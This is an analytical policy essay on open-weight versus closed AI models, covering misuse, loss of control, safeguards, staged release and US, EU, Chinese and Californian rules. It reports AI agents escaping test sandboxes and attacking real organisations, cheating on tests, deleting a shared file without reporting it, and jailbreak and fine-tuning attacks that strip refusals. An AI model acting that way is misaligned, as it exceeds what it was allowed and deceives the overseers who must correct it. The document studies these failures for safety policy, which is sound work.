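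Open models would cause only part of the increase, because closed models help too. The open models' share depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. The computer study suggests those safeguards were weak in 2025, and closed developers have tightened them since.

The trials also tested only novices, who face every barrier at once. A trained scientist already has laboratory skill and may need help with just one part of a project. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The case shows the value of monitoring, which would have been impossible if the scientists had run an open model on their own machines, though the announcement does not establish what they intended or how much Claude helped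 them.

Weak results from mid-2025 models are reasonable evidence that those models gave novices limited help. They are poor evidence about GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and no evidence about trained scientists. According to Zhang, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. His claim is too strong if it means that no trial should ever reduce concern, but a single small trial of older models cannot settle how much open models help with biological weapons.

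People on both sides can support controls on materials, since these work whichever model an attacker uses. Narayanan, Kapoor and Toner all recommend that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. AI may weaken screening too. In SecureBio's test of whether an agent could evade commercial screening software, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, while every version with its normal safeguards refused to try. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduced an earlier test of this ability, recommends that all developers suppress the ability in their models and take particular care with open weights. If open models reach the same level within months, DNA suppliers have about that long to improve their screening.

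## Whether the argument covers loss of control as well as misuse

AI safety researchers call it misuse when a person, such as a hacker or terrorist, decides to do harm and then uses a model to help. They use "loss of control" for cases in which a model acts against its operators' intentions. In July, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI wanted them to.

The futility argument depends on attackers being free to choose the least guarded model that is good enough, and nobody makes that choice in an accident. If a developer trains its model to stay out of other people's systems, the training still helps prevent accidents with that model after open models catch up, because there is no attacker to switch to a rival model.

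Suppose that closed models cause 60 serious accidents a year and open models cause 40, and that better training and monitoring halve the closed models' figure. The total falls from 100 to 70. If these were deliberate attacks, the 30 attackers whom the closed models turned away could switch to an open model, and the total would stay near 100. Safety measures against accidents could also drive some customers to open models if they make closed models slow or expensive, but those customers have a weaker reason to switch than a criminal whose requests a closed model refuses.

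### The most capable systems

A model that gets stuck easily can do only limited damage by itself. In the joint British and American tests in July, Kimi K3 completed much less of a simulated attack on a company than the best US models did, so the systems most able to cause a serious accident were closed.

Some of these models had not been released, including the research prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Only the developer can run an unreleased model, so rules for a few companies are well suited to addressing this danger, however many open models exist.

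Narayanan, Kapoor and Toner, who all criticise nonproliferation, leave room for this exception.

The main objection is that the most capable closed systems soon have open equivalents. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Thousands of people can now run such a model without anyone watching it, and nobody can recall it. In the example above, if wider use raised the open models' accidents from 40 to 200 a year, the measures on closed models would still prevent 30 accidents a year, but only about 12% of the total.

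An accident may not require a model near the frontier. Willison (2026) quotes the security expert Thomas Ptacek, who believed that an open-weight model from 2025, with suitable hacking tools, could escape and attack most networks as OpenAI's models had. Ptacek thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's test environments were more secure. This is an expert's guess rather than an experimental result, but it is a reason not to treat loss of control as a problem only for the newest models.

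### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Each test gave a model a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to find. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, built by an outside company, left it connected. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, without the hacking filters Anthropic puts on its commercial models.

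| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | As a real company that was part of the exercise |
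| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | As part of a full replica of the internet, until it concluded otherwise and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | As part of a simulation |

Anthropic first described three of these cases on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to their surroundings as simulated. By September it had decided that this assessment was too generous.

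To test the explanation, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results without the preceding work were much more likely to identify them as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue and had recklessly pursued its task.

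The other two models Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The internal model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, but that may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

These are serious failures of control, though much narrower than an AI system pursuing its own plans. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between copies and no goal beyond the exercise. It had also told the models to hack something, and it thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

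On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in another test where the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A faulty internet connection therefore does not explain every incident. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that AISI also saw unauthorised actions from OpenAI's agents.

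Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, so measures applied to that one company could have been enough. Monitoring could also have helped. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, and that Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked the three main cases. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on that reasoning and wrongly treated the environment as simulated. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe either, so measures can fail even when they target the right company.

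The company could also search for further cases. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as bad. No one could run such a search across private copies of an open model.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The open model Kimi K3's escape from a test became public on 5 August. Frontier Security, an American company, had been testing how well the model could defend computer systems. The company used test software from AISI, but AISI did not run the test, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The software's network settings contained an error, and the model reached the open internet.

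K3 used its access to download the test's answers instead of solving the problem. It did not attack anyone, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), which credits Wired with first reporting Frontier Security's account. The outcome was much milder than in Anthropic's incidents. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* adds that K3 did not need a previously unknown software flaw.

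Paul Kassianik, who worked on the test, said K3 "doesn't have the guardrails to prevent it from cheating or escaping" (quoted in Cyber Security News, 2026). But Claude models, which are closed, had also used internet access that their testers did not know about, and had done far more damage with it, so the contrast between open and closed models is less clear than his remark suggests. The important difference is that Anthropic could still add protections for every customer, while the version of K3 that escaped was already public.

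Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 in October provide more direct evidence of disobedience. The company explicitly prohibited the model from writing out code it had memorised. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced such code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Checking only the answers would not have revealed the violation. Irregular warned that rewarding such answers during training could reinforce the behaviour, and advised users to test whether a model obeys restrictions before giving it more freedom.

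GLM-5.3 can also carry out longer attacks than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained tasks, whereas GLM-5.3 completed three long simulated attacks. Breaking a rule about memorised code harms nobody, but a model with the same tendency could do real damage with access to a company's network.

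Engadget identifies Irregular as the evaluation partner whose error let closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta leave their test environments. The error shows that even specialists can fail to contain the models they test, though it doesn't undermine Irregular's findings on GLM-5.3.

### Cheating rates for open and closed models

Single incidents depend on which models testers happened to watch and which mistakes they made, so giving many models the same tasks allows a better comparison. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, does this for cheating and classifies the results under loss of control.

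*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary, or meets a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

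| Model | Weights | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Closed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Closed | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

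The open models came from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. None of these four models was among the seven, out of 20, that cheated least. That alone is weak evidence of a connection between openness and cheating, because four models placed at random would all miss the top seven about 15% of the time. The cheating rates are also imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

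Keeping a model's weights private does not by itself make the model obedient. Closed models differ from each other much more than they differ in general from open ones. Google's closed models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and the two worst models on the list are both closed.

OpenAI's recent history supports this. METR found in the summer that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more on software tasks than any other public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure, because METR's estimate of the length of task it could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how the cheating was counted. OpenAI acknowledged that the model overstepped users' intentions more often than its predecessor, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t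 measure it* reports. A few months later, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but OpenAI kept both models closed, so openness cannot explain the contrast.

Results also depend on the choice of test. In AISI's hacking tests, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. On a test that was accidentally impossible to solve, one model persisted to the point of running code on an outside internet service.

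### What publishing the weights changes

Publishing a model's weights does not change them, so a model is as likely to cheat after release as before. The evidence points to training as the main cause of differences in how models behave. Anthropic found that adding exercises in good behaviour to a model's training reduced its biased reasoning, though the company could not identify a single root cause. Open developers could use the same methods. Faisal also cites Anthropic's August research, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

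The people who run a model affect its behaviour too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three sets of instructions. A strict warning with a list of forbidden actions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under stricter instructions. Careful instructions can therefore make an open model safer, but a careless operator can leave them out or weaken the model's training through fine-tuning.

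Open models did show a clear weakness in another of Gray Swan's tests, which hides instructions in ordinary content, such as a web page, to see whether they take over an agent. Under 15 attacks, the chance of a takeover was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only 2.3% for the closed Gemini 4 Argon, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). A hijacked agent combines both dangers, because a criminal is misusing it and its operator has lost control of it. The victim, rather than the attacker, chooses the model, so a developer that makes its model harder to hijack protects its customers even if every rival model remains vulnerable.

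The lasting effect of openness is to make unsafe models harder to replace. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic can withdraw an older model and move all its customers to a better one. If Mythos 5 had been an open model, and half its users had kept it while the rest switched to one of the newer models, the average rate in that situation would still be about 55%.

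## Whether open models can be tested and safeguarded before release

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, so its protections have to be in place beforehand. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes 16 unsolved problems in making such models safe, most of which concern what people can do to a model once they have its weights.

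### How often current models refuse

In 2026, three organisations tested how Z.ai's open models respond to dangerous requests.

| Tester | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Ten exploit-building tasks | Refused none |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did |
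| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Tasks in offensive hacking and sensitive biology | Refused none |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Simulated attempts to get around its safeguards | 64% to 100% succeeded |

CAISI clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each of its 30 hacking requests, because the same technical work is often legitimate. GLM-5.2 refused most of them even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The exploit-building tasks had no openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 attempted them all. An attacker can therefore get a lot of help by not giving a reason.

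The wording of the tasks probably also explains why SaferAI saw no refusals from the same model. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark, The Next Web reports. Such refusals are good protection against criminals, but they also hindered Hugging Face when it tried to investigate a break-in.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques against GLM-5.3 that never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so their result needs confirmation from other testers. Even a 64% success rate, the lowest in their range, would leave little protection against a patient attacker. If attempts are independent, at least one of two would succeed 87% of the time (1 − 0.36²).

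Z.ai could train its models to refuse more reliably, but people who hold a model's weights can remove its refusals. CAISI did not test any altered copies, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. One person can alter a model and share it, as Tse and colleagues point out, so most people who misuse an altered model don't need to know how to alter one.

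Closed models have weak safeguards too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the companies can still fix those weaknesses.

Some safeguards survive release because the person running the model wants to keep them. A company using a model as an office assistant, for example, has no reason to remove its resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none worked. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. But safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, have to withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, because a criminal running the model would want them gone.

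### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not remove its knowledge, so someone who removes the refusals can use that knowledge without having to supply any of it. Developers can try to prevent this by filtering the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. If the filtering removes everything about a dangerous subject, an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

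In a 2025 experiment called *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering greatly reduced what the models knew about these threats, and that the models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. The best safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within dozens of steps. O'Brien also helped write the Casper paper, so it is not an independent check on the experiment.

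O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in several stages, which kept the computing needed for filtering below 1% of that needed to train the model. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and that a fast first check flags 95% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. A slower, more careful check then has to process only the 59,000 flagged documents. Without the second check, the developer would discard about five harmless documents for every dangerous one. In either case, the 500 dangerous documents that the first check missed would stay in the data. O'Brien and colleagues' filter also discarded many harmless documents, which could make a model worse at legitimate biology.

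The models could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An attacker who has the right documents, or whose model can search the web for them, may therefore not need to retrain the model. This might help a novice less, because a model that knows nothing about a field may search poorly, just as non-experts are worse than experts at finding technical information online. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

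Other attempts have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2025) also reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering, and Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models that resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But Wallace and colleagues found that filtering did not work on gpt-oss. It is hard to say why, since developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to filter it. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on behaviors such as using rude language or agreeing to harmful requests.

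That limitation is serious for hacking, because a model learns to attack software from much of the same material that teaches it to write and repair software. Casper and colleagues list how to separate the two as an open question. Filtering pretraining data would also have missed the immediate cause of GLM-5.3's hacking skill, which was later training.

Nobody has shown that filtering works in a model as large as Kimi K3. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that remain, or work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. The filter also has to work in every language in the data. If it fails, the developer may find out only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. That risk gives a company in a close race a strong reason not to try filtering.

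### Training that resists later changes

A developer can also try to make the finished model hard to alter. In one approach, the developer imitates an attacker during training by repeatedly fine-tuning the model on harmful material, then adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning works less well. In another, called unlearning, the developer trains the model to lose particular knowledge. Some researchers have tried teaching models false facts about dangerous procedures, but the models do not reliably stick to those facts when someone asks in a different way.

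These methods perform much better in their inventors' tests than in other teams' tests. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues estimate that when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Each defence trains the model against a narrow set of attacks, and an attacker can use a different one. Most tests have also covered only fine-tuning, so there is less evidence about other ways of changing a model. The defences that last tend to reduce the model's fluency and general knowledge.

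Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that raises an attacker's bill from 50 cents to $50 makes the attack 100 times as expensive, but it will not stop someone who can pay $1,500 a day for the servers that run Kimi K3. The cost would be higher for the largest models, which Tse and colleagues think only well-resourced attackers can fine-tune and run. An attacker may also have trouble getting suitable training material, though nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

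Sharing weakens these defences further, because one person who breaks a defence can publish the altered model for everyone else. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of breaking it, and their attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.999^1000). A defence inside an open model may therefore have to stop every attacker, whereas people attacking a closed model each have to get past its defence themselves.

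Combining methods has not solved the problem yet. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, some unlearning techniques stopped models from using dangerous information in a user-supplied document. But fine-tuning could undo that protection, even though the models' ignorance of the subject was much harder to reverse. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make such fine-tuning burdensome. They consider it an open question whether developers can make it burdensome enough to matter.

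### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a few people access first, then more people, and publishes the weights last. Until then the developer can filter requests, watch for unexpected uses, and strengthen the model or cancel the release. OpenAI did this over nine months with GPT-2.

A developer could add a stage in which users run most of a model on their own computers while the developer keeps the remaining layers on its servers. Nobody could then use the whole model without the developer's cooperation. But this would be slow, because the two sides would have to exchange data for every fragment of text. An attacker could also try to reconstruct the missing layers, which was easy in experiments on small models when the hidden portion was small. Casper and colleagues found little evidence on how much of a frontier model would have to stay hidden.

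Two other options are experimental and far from practical for large models. A developer could lock a model to particular secure chips, but every user would then need those chips. Or the developer could publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can do this for models with tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3 has more than 25,000 times as many.

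All of these arrangements delay the moment when outsiders get full control of the model. They make the final release safer only if the developer learns something from the earlier stages and acts on it. The choice of early users affects what the developer can learn. Vetted security companies can measure how well a model finds flaws, but their use shows little about how criminals would use it.

### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

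Z.ai put a staged release into practice in August 2026 when it delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The model had become better at exploiting software flaws than the company intended, and Z.ai wrote in the model card that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The company planned to use the two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

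Z.ai had tried the model with outside partners by then. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The 2,436 software flaws that Z.ai advertised at the launch were found in these trials. The findings were evidence of what GLM-5.3 could do for defenders, and indirectly for attackers, but not of whether its safeguards worked.

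Much less is known about what happened during the two weeks. 凤凰网 reports that Li Zixuan of Z.ai described them as a comprehensive safety assessment. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners were to take part. The model card published with the weights lists scores for coding, hacking and office work but no results from safety tests. The day after the release, Cornelißen concluded that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved.

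Z.ai said it had added three kinds of protection:

- **Screening:** separate systems check for risky requests.
- **Monitoring:** the company watches what the model does as it works.
- **Refusals:** further training teaches the model to reject malicious tasks.

Of Z.ai's safeguards, only the model's refusals are in the weights. The company also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, but it can enforce this only on its own service, not on private copies. It did not say whether it had changed the weights during the two weeks.

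One visible change was in the licence. GLM-5.2 came with the permissive MIT licence, but GLM-5.3's licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months, including affiliates' revenue, to pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause could get a few giant cloud companies that serve many customers to adopt safeguards, but it exempts smaller hosts and everyone who runs the model privately. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model whose weights came out a day earlier, has the MIT licence, which requires no review.

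Anthropic's tests, published 32 days after the release, are the best available evidence of how well the model's refusals worked after the delay. Even if Z.ai strengthened the refusals during the delay, simple techniques still defeated them at least 64% of the time. They may have been weaker before, but nobody outside Z.ai can tell without a test of the earlier version.

The delay gave Z.ai's partners a two-week head start, less than a sixth of the 90 days that software maintainers usually get to fix a reported flaw. Z.ai also set the release date before the assessment was complete. It might still have postponed the release after a bad result, but it did not say publicly what result would have made it wait longer.

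Governments can test an open model before its weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 seven days after its launch and four days before its weights came out. The assessments of GLM-5.3 by CAISI, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute all came after its release, despite Z.ai's delay.

### How far to trust a "safe to release" verdict

Testers can evaluate a closed model as customers will use it, with its filters on. If someone later finds a better way to use the model for hacking, the developer can test it again and change the filters. But an assessment of an open model has to cover anything people might make from its weights for as long as copies exist.

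GLM-5.2 is a good example of how much that can be. Z.ai published its weights on 16 June and announced GLM-5.3, built on the same base model, 59 days later. These are Z.ai's own scores for both:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |
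| Terminal Bench 3.0, long tasks on a computer | 4.6% | 28.3% |

If a regulator had set a limit of 40% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 would have passed with a score more than 15 points below it. The same base model with more training would have exceeded the limit by more than 14 points. A test in June would have correctly passed the file that Z.ai published, but it would not have shown what a skilled developer could make from that file. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff or computing power, but another AI company could do similar work and publish the result.

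Better settings and software tools can raise a model's score without further training, as new settings did in the Japanese institute's tests of GLM-5.3. New hardware can also improve a model's results by making it cheaper to run for longer.

A developer therefore needs a safety margin. Let *m* be the ability measured before release, *g* the largest gain that later training and tools could add, and *T* the level at which the model becomes dangerous. The release is safe only if:

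*m* + *g* < *T*

For GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, *g* was at least 30 points. Tse and colleagues also conclude, without using this formula, that the test scores that trigger extra precautions should be lower for open models than for closed ones. A closed model can score higher before it needs those precautions because its filters and access controls reduce the risk.

Nobody can measure *g* directly. The closest substitute is to attack the model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. These tests have no standard method, and their results change with the training material, the settings and the type of attack. If the testers fail to make a model dangerous, an attacker with more time or a better idea may still succeed.

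Testing only the unaltered model also encourages developers to train it to refuse the kinds of questions that testers ask. This can earn a good safety score and is cheaper than filtering the training data, but it gives much less protection after release. If testers scored the model after trying their best to remove its safeguards, shallow refusals would do little to raise its score.

Confidence in a finding that a model is safe should also fall over time. If there is a 98% chance in each three-month period that nobody finds a way to make a released model dangerous, the chance that nobody does so within three years is only 78% (0.98^12). The developer of a closed model faces the same discoveries but can respond to each one. A finding that a model is dangerous lasts longer, because once testers have gotten it to build working exploits, better tools will not remove that ability.

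Testers can still conclude that a model is safe. That conclusion can be quite strong for a small model that stays far below the danger level even after serious attempts to enhance it, and weak for one just below that level. A useful conclusion would specify the attacker it assumes, including their budget, skill, training material and time. OpenAI described its assumed attacker for gpt-oss, so others can judge whether the assumptions still hold as computing gets cheaper. They couldn't do this if OpenAI had said only that the model passed its safety tests.

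## Which developers current laws and testing schemes reach

The main AI laws in Europe and California apply to developers that publish their models' weights as well as to developers of closed models. They still miss many open releases because the model took too little computing to train, the company is too small, or the regulator cannot reach it. The US government's review of new models is largely limited to a few developers of closed models, and people who call safety rules futile often assume that the other rules are too.

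In this table, "operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

| Scheme | What brings a model in | Before release | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Hacking ability above a secret threshold | Government access for up to 30 days | Reportedly exempts the model |
| CAISI's tests of Chinese models | CAISI's own choice | No duty | Lets CAISI test without the developer's help |
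| EU AI Act | Any general-purpose model, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation; above the threshold, also safety tests and risk reduction | Removes some paperwork, but only below the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | A public report on the model | None |
| China's generative AI rules | A service for the public in China | Security assessment and registration for many services | Weights alone do not trigger the rules |

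### The American review

The American review began with the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to develop classified hacking tests and lets the director of the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A model dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and it does not mention open weights.

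The exemption for open models comes from the detailed framework that officials drew up afterwards. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would leave out open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes a narrower exemption, for open models from American companies. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, it was still unknown which models the framework covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

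Closed developers have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, on 26 June, which was limited to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the government had approved a broad launch. An American company that publishes its weights reportedly faces no such review.

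Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the reported exemption for open-weight models makes no sense (*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a misconfiguration during a hacking test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The exemption would then free that model from review, even though publishing the weights would make any mistake permanent.

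A threshold based on ability would already leave out weaker models, so the exemption for open models matters only for those above the threshold. This weakens the defence that the exemption is justified because open models trail the best closed ones. An open model above the threshold is no longer a remote possibility, since Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks.

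CAISI can test open models that the framework leaves out, because anyone can download them. But its results usually come too late to affect the release. CAISI (2026) published its summary on GLM-5.2 a month after the weights came out. Kimi K3 was an exception because Moonshot AI offered it as a hosted service for 11 days before publishing the weights. GLM-5.2 was hosted for only three days before its weights came out. A rule requiring a few weeks of hosted access before the weights are published would give testers time to find a problem while the developer could still act on it.

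### Europe's relief for open models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever their developers are based. Developers must document how they built a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those that publish the weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties.

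The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to a model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model against simulated attacks, assess and reduce the serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

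A rough calculation shows which open models the threshold catches. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, counting only the parameters the model uses for that token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the European threshold at:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, which are much smaller than K3, on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Training K3 on that many tokens would have taken about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the European threshold but less than a quarter of California's.

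Some weaker open models may not get the relief either, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that restrict use above a certain scale or require some users to buy a separate commercial licence. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate an agreement with Moonshot AI, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). GLM-5.3's licence also sets conditions for the largest companies.

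The Act does much less about people who alter a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The original developer has to consider such misuse in its risk assessment, but the person who makes the dangerous copy has no duty to test it.

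The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell the developer to withdraw or recall a model. A recall could remove the weights from official download pages but not from private computers. A Chinese company with little business in Europe might ignore both the order and the fine.

### California's larger threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning they do themselves. They must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. The law treats open and closed developers alike, because making a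 model available for copying or modification counts as a release. Neither needs the state's approval.

The two thresholds exclude many open developers. Z.ai reported revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) for 2024 in its share prospectus. Even if it trained a large enough model, its revenue would have to grow nearly twelvefold before the stricter duties applied.

SB 53 also addresses marginal risk by excluding dangers from information that people can already get from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that an open rival gives the same answers, and new model releases do not raise the baseline for measuring marginal risk.

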